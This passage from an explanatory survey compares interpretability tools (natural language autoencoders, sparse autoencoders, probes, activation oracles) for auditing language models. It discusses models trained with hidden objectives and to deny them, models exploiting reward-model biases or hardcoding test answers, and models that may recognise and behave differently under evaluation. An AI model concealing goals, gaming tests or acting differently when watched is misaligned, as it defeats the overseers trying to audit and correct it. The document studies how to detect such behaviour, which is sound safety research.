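Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and read descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. SAEs did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. They had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects those habits. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented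 documents, so the missing feature, a gap that an open vocabulary avoids, probably explains much of the failure.

The NLA's success depended on choosing a good layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

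It's also unclear where the idea in the verbalizer's descriptions came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this knowledge. That is useful to an auditor, but it isn't the same as reading the knowledge from the activation. One could test this by giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a recipe with chocolate. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, that information would be coming from the verbalizer's weights.

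Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, found them almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA helped them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

### When better questions work as well

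*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader basis for comparing tools than a single hidden objective. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation, and were trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

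With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. A helper model wrote varied openings, and the model being studied continued them as raw text outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on models with stronger training against confession. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall.

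On one type of model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with text openings from the helper model. Both the internal tools and better prompts helped the agent find a bias that it usually missed in ordinary conversation.

Some of the failures came from how the agent used the evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between the evidence a tool provides and the agent's success with it the tool-to-agent gap. Because of this gap, a low score in *AuditBench* is not clear evidence that a tool's output was uninformative.

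*AuditBench* predates NLAs and didn't include them. Its SAE, logit lens and oracle tools also read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, whereas the agents in the Haiku audit could provoke a strange reply and then read the activations behind it. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A fairer test of NLAs would compare them with the helper-written prompts that did best in *AuditBench*.

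In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, which they call the elicitation confounder. If a good question would get a model to reveal its behaviour, a tool that reads activations may appear to succeed only because the comparison used worse questions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as saying yes only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and others learned a false explanation that named irrelevant factors. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict more.

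Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's own explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it, and W the tool's output. Then the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has the rest. If the tool reveals 0.02 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it only repeats what the model's explanation already revealed, the limit is zero.

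When the models explained themselves correctly, reading their explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based estimates of each factor's influence on the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues find that these tools' outputs mostly reflect which factors are in the prompt and their values, and reveal little about which factors matter.

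*Pando* did not test NLAs or activation oracles, but the same difficulty could arise with them. A description of the activation might correctly list logging, risk and the user's trust score without showing which one determined the answer.

### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

Researchers have used both approaches to study evaluation awareness, which matters because if a model behaves well only during tests, the tests don't show how it will behave in use.

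With their NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, mostly where the model never voiced suspicion. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus declined and voiced no suspicion, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

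Because one mention in 50 descriptions was enough to flag a transcript, even rare mistakes add up. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, the chance of at least one mention in 50 would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Ordinary coding sessions provide a check on this. The researchers flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That is reassuring, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. The results are most convincing for evaluations with rates far above 5%.

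This comparison with ordinary use was one of three manipulations. In another, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The third was steering. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding this vector raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. It shows that the verbalizer can recognise a vector for being tested, but not that the verbalizer was right about the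 unsteered transcripts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the model may represent only that the prompt looks artificial. All three results are compatible with this objection. Research on probes shows how serious the problem can be.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their best probes from six training sets had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83. The one they chose for further tests scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The chosen probe classified all prompts from an insider trading test as tests, and 94% of those from a test for deliberate underperformance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same contrasting prompts on models of many sizes and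 reports that the signal grows with size.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from only 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no such mention, so even a perfect probe couldn't have produced a high correlation. Still, for most of the models, random directions predicted these mentions about as well as the probes did.

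*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether such probes respond to a prompt's format. Researchers often train them on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in both purpose and layout. Devbunova added conversational prompts from a test dataset and real users' requests rewritten as exam questions. The table shows how many prompts of each kind two probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests. The usual probe was trained only on exam-style tests and conversational requests, while the balanced one was trained on all four kinds.

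| Prompt | Usual probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real request in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise exam questions. To see why, suppose an activation's first coordinate is 2 for tests and 0 for real requests, and its second is 3 for exam format and 0 for conversation. The usual training set contrasts exam-format tests, (2, 3), with conversational real requests, (0, 0), so the difference of means is w = (2, 3), with a threshold of 6.5. The probe then misclassifies a real request in exam format, (0, 3), as a test because it scores 9, and a conversational test, (2, 0), as a real request because it scores 4. If the training set includes all four combinations, the averages are (2, 1.5) for tests and (0, 1.5)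 for real requests, so w = (2, 0) and the threshold is 2. The same two prompts now score 0 and 4, so the probe classifies both correctly.

The balanced probe may not have learned to recognise tests either. Devbunova trained and tested it on prompts from the same four sources. Its conversational tests were all opening lines from one collection of dialogues, so it could have learned to recognise that collection instead. A stricter experiment would test the probe on sources left out of its training.

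The studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't show which approach measures evaluation awareness better. Researchers could also test an NLA on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. If the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing for real requests in exam format, but not for conversational tests, the objection about artificial-looking prompts would be right.

### What each reading costs

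A linear probe takes about 10,000 multiplications and additions to process an activation with 5,000 coordinates. An NLA generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Each token takes roughly two operations per model parameter, so one description from a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 27 trillion operations, almost three billion times as many as the probe.

This difference determines where the methods can be used. A developer can run a probe on every token of every conversation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. They also rule out reading every token during a production training run.

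The two approaches differ less in training compute. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours, after a separate warm start. Nguyen and colleagues used about 40 processor-hours for their entire study of a 70-billion-parameter model, including 480 probes and the steering experiments. But each new feature needs another probe and another set of labelled examples, whereas one NLA can describe anything its layer allows. For a hundred features, writing and checking the examples could easily cost more than the computing.

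| | Probe | Open-ended description |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | The feature and labelled examples | A trained verbalizer and a choice of activations |
| A concept nobody thought of | Cannot name it | May name it |
| A feature already known | Usually detects it more accurately | May leave it out |
| How several concepts relate | Needs a probe for each relation | Can state it in a sentence |
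| Typical error | Responds to something that merely accompanies the feature | Adds plausible but false details |
| Measuring errors | Possible with labelled examples, but the rate may change on new data | Possible for claims about the text, rarely for claims about processing |
| Cost per activation | One weighted sum of the coordinates | About 500 generated tokens for an NLA |

SAEs and activation oracles fall between the two columns because an SAE is limited to the features in its dictionary and an oracle is limited to the questions people ask it.

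### From a description to a probe

The approaches have different weaknesses, so researchers can use one to suggest a concept and the other to test it. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, for example, the descriptions suggested that it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went on to search the training data, but if they hadn't been able to, they could have tested that idea with the other approach.

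The first step would be to turn the theme into a claim that could be false, such as "the model represents the user's first language as Russian, and this makes it reply in Russian". The most obvious alternative explanation is that the activations only represent something Russian in the conversation, such as vodka. The probe's training examples have to distinguish between these two possibilities.

One way is to add a sentence to the system prompt and keep the user's English message the same. The sentence could take four forms:

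| | Mentions Russian | Doesn't mention Russian |
|---|---|---|
| User is a Russian speaker | "The user's first language is Russian." | "The user grew up in Moscow and learned English at school." |
| User is an English speaker | "The user is an American who teaches Russian." | "The user's first language is English." |

The researchers would write many versions of each sentence and record the activation at the end of the user's message, where the words are identical. They would then subtract the average for English speakers from the average for Russian speakers. Since both groups mention Russian equally often, the subtraction should mostly cancel the effect of the word "Russian". To check this, they could test the probe on wordings they hadn't used to build it.

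The next test uses conversations other than those the claim came from. If the claim is right, the probe should score higher before replies that switch to Russian than before similar replies that stay in English. Fresh data are important because an NLA produces many claims. If researchers test 40 false claims and each has a 5% chance of passing, two will pass on average.

A probe that passes could scan far more conversations than the NLA can. It might find cases where the model treats the user as a Russian speaker but still replies in English, which a search for Russian replies would miss. Running the NLA on a few of the highest-scoring conversations could then reveal what else the probe responds to.

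Steering can test the second half of the claim. The researchers would subtract the probe's direction in conversations that had switched to Russian and see whether the model replied in English. They would also add it to ordinary English conversations. Random vectors of the same length should have much less effect, and a direction for Spanish speakers should lead to Spanish. A direction that only makes Russian words more likely could pass all these tests, so the researchers would also need to look for an effect that doesn't involve Russian words. For instance, a model that represents the user as a non-native speaker might explain English idioms more often.

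If the probe works but steering has no effect, the model may represent the user's first language without using it in this way. Or the probe may have found a direction that later layers don't use, as with the invented places in Galeone and colleagues' experiments. The researchers could try other layers and ways of fitting the direction before giving up the claim.

This procedure can only test ideas that somebody or something suggests. In the experiment with hints, a probe would have worked, but the descriptions would have given researchers no reason to build one. Denamganaï got the idea from earlier research on hints and obtained the labels by rerunning the model without the hints.
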